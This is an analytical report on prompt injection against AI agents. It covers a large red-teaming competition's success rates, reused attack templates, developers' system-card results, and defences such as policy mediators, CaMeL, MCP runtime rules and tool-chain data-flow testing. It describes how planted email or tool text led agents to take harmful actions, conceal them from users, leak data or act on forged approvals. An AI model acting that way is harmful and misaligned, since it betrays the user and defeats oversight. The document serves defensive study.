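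The success rate here also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%, whereas dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

### Hiding the attack from the user

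An attack generally also had to stay hidden to count as a success. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and text in a marketing message gets the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to look further.

A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply on concealment and sometimes on other criteria, such as whether it misled the user. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, two used only the language model, and seven used only the program. Concealment therefore affected the score in 34 scenarios.

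This requirement lowers the rates considerably, and by different amounts for different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed the check, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of harmful actions is therefore about 8 times that of Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 17 times for the published rates.

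The figure an owner should use depends on the harm. If someone can still correct the mistake, as with a deadline the owner hasn't seen, concealment is much of the danger. But a bank transfer may be just as hard to recover when the agent reports it afterwards as when the agent hides it.

### Tool calling, coding and computer use

The competition covered three kinds of agent. Tool-calling agents worked with services such as shops, medical systems and home devices. Coding agents read and changed software projects. Computer-use agents looked at screenshots and operated a mouse and keyboard.

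| Setting | Scenarios designed | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

The intervals are probably much too narrow for predicting how other agents of the same kind would do. They are about as wide as they would be if every attempt were independent, but thousands of attempts shared the same few scenarios and often the same participant. There were only eight computer-use scenarios, so one or two easier ones could change the computer-use average substantially.

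The ranking also doesn't hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable in computer use (1.1%) than in tool calling (0.6%), and so was Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% against 8.9%). Three models weren't tested in the computer-use scenarios because they can't process images, so the averages don't all cover the same models.

The difference between 4.82% and 2.51% in this table could come from the architecture, the realism of the scenarios or the difficulty of the attackers' goals. The competition can't separate these explanations, so the table doesn't show that coding agents are safer by design. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding tools, and they suspect that these scenarios look more like the data developers use in safety training. In some of the tool-calling scenarios, a language model invented the tools' results.

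A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Across the models, attack success rate correlated only weakly (−0.31) with the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and the correlation was not statistically significant. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* treats this as a reason to compare models' security directly instead of inferring it from their capability.

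### What 0.5% becomes after 100 attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For *p* = 0.5% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, so an attacker who can send 100 emails would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one through, even against the most resistant model in the competition.

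But attempts aren't independent. One reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the results. If participants spread their attempts evenly, those 13 scenarios are equally hard and nobody can break the other 24, the success rate in the 13 would be about 1.4% per attempt. After 100 attempts, an attacker would have a 76% chance of success in each of the 13 and no chance in the rest, for an average of 27% across all 37 instead of 39%. More attempts could never raise that average above 35%.

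In general, when the success rate varies between cases, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the share of cases that an attacker will eventually break. CAISI's 80% after 25 attempts is an example. The assumption that nobody can break the other 24 scenarios is extreme, though. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario, and a scenario with a true success rate of 0.9% would still have about a one in twenty chance of going unbroken after that many.

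Attackers can learn from earlier attempts. Participants could revise their text after seeing how the agent responded, and they could reuse text that had worked elsewhere. One template, with minimal changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Once a text has worked, its chance of working again is much higher than 0.5%. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half succeeded again.

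An attacker can also develop attacks on one model and use them against another. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition and tried each one on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the others. In the competition, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 1.0%, so an attacker with one of those 44 texts has a much better chance than the average participant had. Practising on a weak model helped much less. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, whose weights anyone can download, worked against Claude Opus 4.5.

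So the 39% is too high an estimate for someone who repeats mediocre attacks on a randomly chosen scenario, and too low for a skilled attacker who sees the results and adapts. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) points out that successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. This is some evidence that attackers don't quickly run out of weaknesses to exploit. But many of those successes used similar texts in the same scenario, so the number of broken scenarios may not have risen at the same rate.

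### What developers report about newer models

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. The figures in the table below come from the cards for models released in 2026, as reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Fable 5, The Decoder for Claude Opus 5 and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the table doesn't rank the current models.

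| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
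| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |

Across the four rows for Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate ranges from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts, so a buyer can learn little from a single figure. The rows also show the limits of the independence formula again. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would reach about 79% after eight attempts, but the attackers needed 200.

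Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 can reasonably be compared on Gray Swan's benchmark because the same developer reported both results. The success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Small gaps on that benchmark mean less. Claude Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2.8%, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the later models of those names as one underlying model with different safeguards. If that is also true of version 5, the 0.2-point difference is not evidence of a difference in the underlying model.

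Attacks on Claude Opus 5 also had a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of those a browser agent meets, the true rate could still be about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every published prompt injection test. It also warns that the newer model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

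The 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol aren't directly comparable, because the first figure allows 15 attempts and the second is a rate per attempt. Converting the second figure to 15 attempts doesn't make them comparable, because the two companies used different attacks and scenarios. The conversion also assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't. Under that assumption, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 44% of the time. The rate for Claude Fable 5 is ambiguous in Digital Applied's headline summary. If 0.41% is a share of attempts, 200 independent attempts would break a scenario 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, the model is far more secure than that.

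Attack success rates for similar Google models can differ widely between evaluations. According to SecurityWeek, an automated attack that keeps promising texts and refines them succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 in an email scenario, down from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0. In the public competition, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.5%. The competition's rate includes every failed attempt, whereas an automated search can discard its failures along the way.

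The attackers also differ in how much of the conversation they can see. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an attacker who has never seen the user's conversation and needs a text that extracts private information from many possible conversations. The competition's participants could read the full conversation.

The tests also differ in whether they include safeguards outside the model. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off their filters so that the models could be tested alone. The Claude Opus 4.6 results include a version with safeguards, which cut the success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter. Because one template worked against so many models, Dziemian and colleagues argue that training models to resist attacks won't be enough, and that developers should also restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text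 from controlling their actions.

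## A policy layer between the model and its tools

Participants in the public competition fooled every model at least some of the time, so a developer may want a defence that still works after the model has been fooled. A mediator is meant to be that defence. The idea behind it is complete mediation, one of the principles for secure systems that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. This principle requires a system to check every access to every object. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends it to every step of an agent's loop.

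### The argument for enforcement outside the model

The argument has three premises:

1. An attacker may mislead the model.
2. The mediator applies its policy without relying on the model's judgement.
3. Every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the mediator.

If these assumptions are true, the mediator blocks every effect that its policy forbids, even when an attacker controls the model's choices. But it will let through a harmful call that the policy permits.

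Few researchers dispute that attackers can mislead models. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as part of a database command. Developers brought SQL injection under control by setting the command's structure before inserting the user's text, after better detection of malicious text had not worked. Natural language has no structure that can be set in advance this way, so Narisetty and colleagues conclude that instructions and data have to be separated outside the model. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds its security tools on this approach.

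Some mediators rely on a model's judgement, which gives an attacker another model to fool. Progent checks each call against rules, but a language model writes those rules from the user's request and can change them during the run. DRIFT uses a model to check whether the agent's next action fits a plan. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both defences with a program that rewrites attacks to suit the target agent. Rewriting raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

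### Effects that bypass the mediator

The third premise is the easiest to break by accident. Suppose the mail agent's owner puts a mediator in front of the tool that sends email and sets it to block messages to strangers. If the agent can also run shell commands and read a file containing the mail password, a command could log in to the mail server and send the message directly, bypassing the mediator. The owner could prevent this by keeping the password out of the agent's reach and blocking network connections that don't go through the mediator.

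A tool's own code can also bypass the mediator. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) considers tools that look harmless but contain hidden behaviour. The mediator might permit a request for the weather in Paris, while the tool's code reads a private file and sends it elsewhere. Ravindran and Deochake therefore inspect tools before admitting them, partly by running them and recording what they do. On 16 tools, half of them malicious, their best set-up classified 14 correctly (88%).

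*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out two more gaps. Some policy layers run in the same process as the agent, so an attacker who compromises the agent may also reach the policy layer. And a mediator that inspects a call's arguments doesn't control the further processes a tool starts. The paper proposes operating-system checks to close both gaps. This is an argument about design, and the paper doesn't measure how often real attackers exploit either gap.

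Even a call that reaches the mediator may be hard to judge. A shell command can do almost anything, so a rule such as "allow the shell tool" permits too much. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, tested shell-command checks adapted from Progent and from one principle of CaMeL, a design that fixes the agent's plan in advance. Neither adaptation measurably improved security over 200 attack cases per set-up, while a defence that changed the model did. The result applies only to these adaptations, but it shows that a check outside the model doesn't guarantee an improvement.

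### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and eight colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Two of the ten had also worked on AgentDojo. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how they fit together. If the user asks the mail agent to summarise the unread mail and file the invoices, CaMeL would work roughly like this:

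1. A planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but none of the mail. It writes a short Python program that lists the unread messages, reads each one, saves any invoices and returns a summary.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the messages as variables, and the planning model never sees their contents.
3. When the program needs to understand a message, for example to decide whether it contains an invoice, it passes the text to a second model. This "quarantined" model can't call tools.
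4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

An email can't make the agent forward the invoices to a stranger, because the program has no line that sends email. But a message could still get the quarantined model to classify a harmful attachment as an invoice, and the program would then save it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker picks between branches that the plan already contains. An attacker could also plant false statements in the summary, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two ways private information could leak through the program's behaviour, one of which relies on triggering an error.

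CaMeL's guarantee assumes that tool descriptions can be trusted. The planning model reads them before it writes the program, so an attacker who wrote one could influence the plan. AgentDojo's attacks are all in tool outputs, so CaMeL's AgentDojo scores don't measure this risk.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in tests by CaMeL's designers with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks and the undefended agent solved 84%. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes and developers pay for.

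Ma and colleagues later ran the designers' code and policies with five other models on three AgentDojo suites, using attacks rewritten for each agent and defence.

| Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, CaMeL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
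| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL's security result holds up very well, but utility fell by 25 to 51 points, much more than the designers' figure of 7. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, CaMeL prevented attacks in only 1.3% of cases and lost about 30% of the tasks, which few owners would accept.

Part of the difference probably comes from the models, because the planning model has to write a correct program without seeing any data, and most of the five are small, cheap models. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also helped design CaMeL, found a similar pattern when several CaMeL agents shared industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered utility by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They also had to describe the format of every tool's output in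 advance, because the planning model can't write a program to handle output whose format it doesn't know.

Better models won't help with some tasks, such as "do everything on my to-do list", because no model can write the program before reading the list. In an evaluation cited by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero and a utility of zero with every model on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

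### Eight rules for an MCP runtime

CaMeL replaces the agent's usual loop. A developer who wants to keep that loop can instead put a mediator in front of the tools. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) sets out eight "invariants", rules that such a mediator should enforce whatever the model does.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| I1 | A tool's description can't create permission to do anything. |
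| I2 | A user's approval doesn't replace a missing permission, and a permission doesn't replace a required approval. |
| I3 | The mediator works out which resource the call will really touch and ignores the caller's own label for it. |
| I4 | A permission belongs to a particular caller, who may be someone acting for the owner. |
| I5 | A permission covers specific actions on specific resources, and ends when it expires or the owner withdraws it. |
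| I6 | When data moves through a managed transfer, the destination must be allowed to receive that kind of data. |
| I7 | Every refusal leaves its own record in the log. |
| I8 | An approval works once, for the request it was given for, and calls must follow the protocol's rules. |

Liu built two mediators that enforce these rules. One, a gateway, checks calls against a list of permissions and keeps little information between calls. The other, HCP, is a stateful runtime that keeps tasks, data and logs together in memory. The two share no policy code. Liu compared them with weaker set-ups on 18 attacks and 25 legitimate tasks, using a fixed script instead of a language model to make the calls.

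| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded (of 18) | Legitimate tasks completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain connection | 18 | 25 |
| Basic checks, user approves every prompt | 11 | 24 |
| Basic checks, user declines high-risk prompts | 3 | 14 |
| Gateway with all eight rules | 0 | 25 |
| Stateful runtime with all eight rules | 0 | 25 |

Asking the user to approve risky calls works badly if the user always gives the same answer. Always approving them lets most of the attacks through, and always declining them loses almost half of the work. The basic checks also refused one legitimate task because they covered only who owned a note, not whom the owner had allowed to read it.

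The gateway and the stateful runtime made the same decisions, so the choice between them affects speed and memory use more than security. Copying a file took about 2.3 milliseconds without a mediator. The runtime added about 0.3 milliseconds and the gateway 0.1 or less. After 1,000 tasks, the runtime's memory use had grown by 7.7 MB, compared with 0.7 MB for the gateway.

Liu then removed 16 checks from the runtime, one at a time. Removing the check for a matching permission let six more attacks succeed. Removing any one of seven other checks let no additional attacks succeed. The runtime still blocked all 18 attacks in six of those cases. In the seventh, without the approval check, three of the 18 trials were inconclusive because the script never reached the step it was meant to attack. Liu's separate tests exposed the damage from each of these seven removals except removing the log, which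 isn't meant to block anything. A runtime can therefore block every attack on a short list even when it is missing a check.

### Permission for each call doesn't keep data in

Suppose the mail agent is allowed to read the owner's contracts and write to the accountant. If an attacker gets it to paste a confidential contract into a message to the accountant, the mediator permits both calls. It checks the caller, the tool and the destination, but nothing marks the contract as confidential once it is ordinary text in an email.

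Liu tested this with real MCP servers and scripted calls. Besides per-call permissions, Liu tried two stricter policies. Under a session budget, the mediator refuses writes and sends once the agent has read something sensitive. With handles, the agent receives a reference to the sensitive data instead of the text, and the mediator checks the destination when the agent asks to move the data. The gateway and the stateful runtime gave the same results in every case tested on both.

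| Scripted workflow | Permission per call | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file with no permission | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret to a permitted web address | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Save a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send a secret whose text the caller already has | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
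| Copy a secret that has no label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

Handles look like the best compromise, since they stopped the leak and still let the legitimate tasks finish. But the agent can't use text it isn't allowed to see. In a related test, the mediator also withheld a sensitive note from a user who had a good reason to read it. Handles also fail if the secret reaches the agent another way, such as in the user's request.

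None of the policies stopped the leak of an unlabelled secret. Somebody has to label data as sensitive before the mediator can protect it. Narisetty and colleagues consider this need for labelling a neglected weakness of the whole approach. A sequence of permitted calls can also cause harms other than leaked secrets.

### Mediation coverage

Tallam identifies seven points in an agent's work at which a policy layer can step in, from forming the plan to writing the audit log. At each point the layer can do more than allow or refuse. For example, it can pause the agent, ask a person, narrow its permissions or undo an action. "Mediation coverage" is one of four properties that Tallam says such a system should have. Expressed as a coverage figure, it is

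mediation coverage = checkpoints guarded ÷ 7

A mediator that acts only just before each tool call scores 1/7, or about 14%.

The fraction helps show what a product leaves out. A check on tool calls, for example, does nothing about a misleading summary. But the fraction measures security poorly because it gives every checkpoint the same weight. An agent that guards six of the seven checkpoints but leaves tool calls unguarded would score 86%, although an attacker could still get it to send money. A complete check on tool calls may improve security more than the other six checks combined.

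*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to emphasize checks made just before a call runs. It describes a mail skill whose code always sends a message, with separate written instructions telling the model what to put in it. A safe version uses a fixed template, while a malicious version tells the model to include a password. Both versions have the same code, so a code review before installation can't tell them apart. Just before the call, the mediator can see the actual message, the user's request and the data that the agent has read.

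Tallam argues for the four properties informally and leaves a full test on a live agent benchmark to future work. So there is no evidence yet on whether fewer attacks succeed against agents with higher mediation coverage.

### Scripted tests and adaptive attackers

Most of these results come from designers who tested their own systems with attacks fixed in advance. Liu wrote the eight rules, both mediators and the 18 attacks, so the perfect scores mainly show that the mediators enforce the rules correctly, not how often a real attacker would find something the rules don't cover.

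Liu also ran live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks, again with fixed attacks. GPT-6.1-Sol never attempted the attacker's goal, so the mediators had nothing to block. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the goal in four sessions without a mediator. With a mediator, it made ten calls aimed at an attacker's goal, and the mediators blocked all ten. A further experiment tested three other models, one of which, DeepSeek-Flash, also rewrote attacks that had failed. None of the three attempted the attacker's goal in 209 conclusive test cases, even without a mediator. This is good news about the models, but it doesn't show whether the mediators can withstand an adaptive attacker.

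That experiment did measure how much the mediators reduced utility. Without an attack, the agents completed the task in 68 of 69 sessions with no mediator, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with the stateful runtime. Utility fell by about 10 points even though the permissions came from AgentDojo's task solutions, which made the policy better informed than a real owner's would be. In the earlier experiment, the mediators often refused harmless-looking calls because the agent had chosen a different date or title from the one in the solution.

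The best evidence from adaptive attacks comes from Ma and colleagues, who didn't design CaMeL. Their program uses a language model to write an attack, counts how often it works and revises it, six times for each goal. PIGuard, a filter that looks for malicious text, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Rewriting barely changed the results for CaMeL, because its checks don't depend on how the attack is worded. The program wasn't told which defence it was attacking, though, and a person who had studied CaMeL's policies could look for harmful actions they permit.

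Narisetty and colleagues tailored an attack to Progent by trying to persuade its rule-writing model to permit the attacker's call. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent, while the tailored attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. They warn that the tailored attack may have been weak, since its softer wording probably made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent also lowered utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

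Li and colleagues report that none of 30 adaptive attacks beat PACE, their own mediator. Even if the 30 were independent and typical, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%. The version they tested can restore some calls it first blocked, and their full mathematical guarantee applies to a stricter version without that feature.

### When a true claim and a false one look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that some attacks are impossible to stop without also blocking legitimate work. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and state that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious instruction, and the agent should pay if the statement is true and refuse if it is false.

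Their proof compares two situations. In *w*₁ the approval is real, and in *w*₂ an attacker invented it. The agent sees some verified evidence and some unverified claims, and everything it sees is the same in both situations. It must therefore pay with the same probability, *p*, in both:

chance of paying the attacker in *w*₂ = *p*

chance of blocking the real refund in *w*₁ = 1 − *p*

The two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that pays 10% of such requests blocks 90% of the genuine ones. Training can change *p*, but it can't lower both error rates at once. The proof applies equally to a mediator with fixed rules, so moving enforcement outside the model doesn't avoid the problem.

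Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise the main objection to their own proof, which is that it doesn't show that such a pair of situations always exists. If the agent can check a digital signature, look up the approval in the department's records or ask the user, the two situations no longer look the same. They respond that attackers can invent an unlimited range of claims, while each kind of check covers only some of them. They expect the problem to grow as agents work with less supervision, but the proof doesn't establish this.

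In their experiments, models often acted on such claims. One test used an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose instructions authorised it only to read emails. The same model, acting as the attacker, wrote emails claiming that the user had agreed to a reply, and revised them up to 15 times in each of three attempts. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't necessarily help. In a separate test of emails that claimed some authority, Llama-3.3-70B sent an unauthorised reply 54.0% of the time, and a version trained to resist injection did so 88.2% of the time.

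A mediator could have stopped all of these unauthorised emails. The users had asked only for things like summaries, so a policy based on the request alone would have refused every call to the sending tool, however convincing the incoming email was. The request alone isn't enough when the user says "pay any refund the head of department has approved", because the mediator then needs a reliable record of what the head of department approved. Without that record, the owner has to choose between the risk of paying unapproved refunds and the risk of refusing approved ones.

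## Tool calls that are harmless alone and harmful in sequence

Liu's leak tests showed that a mediator can permit two calls that together cause harm if it checks each call separately. Testers who try one tool at a time can miss the same kind of failure. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

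The best-known rule about combining tools comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent all of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An attacker can plant an instruction in untrusted content that the agent reads, and the agent may then fetch private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft doesn't work if the agent lacks exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, or a way to send data out.

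Suppose the mail agent's owner removes the tool that sends email. The agent still reads private messages and messages from strangers, but it can't send anything out. The owner then adds a tool that fetches web pages, to look up exchange rates for foreign invoices. A tester who tries this tool alone sees it read public pages and finds nothing wrong. But fetching a page also sends the requested address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain text from the user's mail, so the new tool completes the dangerous combination. Willison points out that a tool that loads an image, or gives the user a link to click, can do the same.

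A single server can hold all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public reports that anyone can file, read private projects and publish proposed code changes. Such servers seem to be rare. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers and confirmed by running them that 1,062 tools had at least one of the three capabilities. Only two tools and two servers had all three. A reviewer who checked servers one at a time and rejected only those with all three capabilities would therefore reject two servers, although 370 had at least one.

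Zhao and colleagues then put together ten sets of three tools, nine of which combined tools from different servers. They attacked each set ten times in the coding application Cursor, with no human approving the calls. Nine of the ten sets leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The set that never leaked data combined largely unrelated tools.

The leak rate also depends on the model. With one of these sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 attempts each. But the attacks used only three styles of wording, so these results are weak evidence that either model would resist an attacker who keeps rewriting the attack.

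Many useful agents break Willison's rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email assistant, which needs all three capabilities because it reads new messages from strangers, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. Willison's rule also covers only data theft, and an agent that can't send anything out may still delete the user's files. Meta's version therefore adds changing the state of a system to the list of dangerous capabilities.

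### Twenty pair tests

With *n* tools, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of different tools. Order matters, because reading a contract and then sending an email can leak the contract, while sending the email first can't. The mail agent's five tools give 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. (The 25 two-call sequences counted earlier include five that call the same tool twice.)

| Tools | Ordered pairs | Covered by 20 pair tests | Ordered triples |
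|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 60 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 0.8% | 117,600 |

An evaluation that tests 20 ordered pairs of tools covers every pair in the five-tool system but almost none in the 50-tool system. Fifty tools is a realistic number. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 popular open-source agent applications, which had 49.9 tools on average. Adding one tool creates ten new pairs to test in a five-tool system and 100 in a 50-tool system. Even testing every pair could miss the theft that Willison describes, which may need three different tools.

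*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the risk grows with the same formula as for repeated attempts. It replaces the number of attempts with the number of possible paths through the tools, and the success rate per attempt with *r*, the average chance that the agent takes a given path and causes harm. With *r* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 2% for 20 pairs of tools and 91% for 2,450. The paper presents this as a rough approximation. The main problem with applying it here is that *r* probably falls as the set of tools grows, because most pairs in a large set are made up of unrelated tools. The 91% is therefore likely to be far too high.

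### Which combinations matter

A pair of tools can leak data only if the first returns something private and the second can send it out, so looking up a time zone and then adding two numbers can't leak anything. Testers can shorten the list of tool sequences to test with data-flow analysis, a method long used on ordinary software. They work out where sensitive or hostile data can enter, which tools can pass it on and where it could do damage.

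Suppose that 8 of the 50 tools return private data and 6 others can send data out. Then only 8 × 6 = 48 pairs need testing for leaks, about 2% of the total. If another 10 tools bring in text from outsiders, there are 480 triples to test instead of 117,600. Invariant Labs (2025) has added a preview of such a method, called toxic flow analysis, to its MCP scanner.

This saves work only if the tester sorts tools correctly, and the tools' descriptions are an unreliable guide. Zhao and colleagues identified 5,666 tools as potentially risky from their descriptions but confirmed a dangerous capability in only 1,062. Some of the others may be harmless, and some may not have run properly in the test.

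The model reads every result, so one tool's output can change what the agent does with another tool even when no data passes between them. Xie and colleagues tested this with installable skills. They gave agents the chance to install something harmful, and on average across five models, the agents did so in 1.1% of trials. When a harmless-looking review skill had first endorsed it, the rate rose to 83.9%. A data-flow analysis that traces private data to tools that can send it out would miss this pair.

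### 365 weaknesses in 20 applications

Wu and colleagues used data-flow analysis to decide which combinations to test. Their 20 applications all ran on GPT-5.1 and had 998 tools in total. Of these, 199 could use data from outside the tool in a high-impact operation, such as running a command or querying a database. The analysis produced 2,388 candidate chains, or about 119 per application. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found 183 were correct at every link.

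Those 200 chains had 740 links, so a typical chain connected four or five tools. Fifty tools can form about 254 million ordered sequences of five, so a list of 119 is manageable by comparison. The manual check shows that most of the listed chains are real, but not how many real chains the analysis missed.

The researchers then ran the chains and confirmed 365 weaknesses in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (82.7%) needed more than one tool and 63 needed only one. When they repeated the test without the chain analysis, they found only 63. The whole study took 68 hours to run, or 3.4 hours per application, so this kind of testing is practical.

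Testers would not find the same problems by checking the 199 high-impact tools individually. A tool for running code works correctly when it runs code, so an isolated test finds no fault. The fault appears only when the agent took the code from a stranger's web page several calls earlier.

The developers probably need to make fewer than 302 separate repairs. All 365 weaknesses end in at most 199 tools, so several chains must share a last tool, and restricting what that tool accepts could fix every chain that ends in it.

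A confirmed weakness also doesn't show how often an attack would succeed, because Wu and colleagues wrote requests that steered the agent through each chain and changed the attack text when the model refused. The attacker was the user in 225 of the 365 cases. The other 140 involved hostile content from outside, and these matter most to a company whose agent serves only trusted employees.

Sequences of tool calls can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this kind that three existing safety benchmarks had missed. They turned each benchmark's known failures into safety rules and gave the rules to the agent. A language model then listed possible workflows in 12 simulated environments and wrote new test cases based on them. Even with the rules, the agent behaved unsafely in more than 20% of the new cases.

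That figure is a share of the cases the model wrote, and nobody knows what share of all possible failures those cases represent. Chen and colleagues say they can't claim completeness because the number of possible unsafe interactions is unlimited. The agents in their main experiment ran on small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so some failures may have happened because the agent's model ignored a relevant rule.

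### The same skills alone and together

Xie and colleagues also tested pairs in which one skill finds a target, such as a file, and the other acts on it. Across nine models and 150 cases, the harmful outcome occurred 0% of the time with only the finding skill, 1.4% with only the acting skill and 33.6% with both.

This contrast is unsurprising because the researchers counted a success only if the second skill acted on the target the first had found. An agent with only one of the skills could therefore hardly score above zero. The differences between models are more informative. Five models took both this test and the one in which a review skill endorses an installation.

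| Model | Harmful action with both skills | Harmful installation after endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% |
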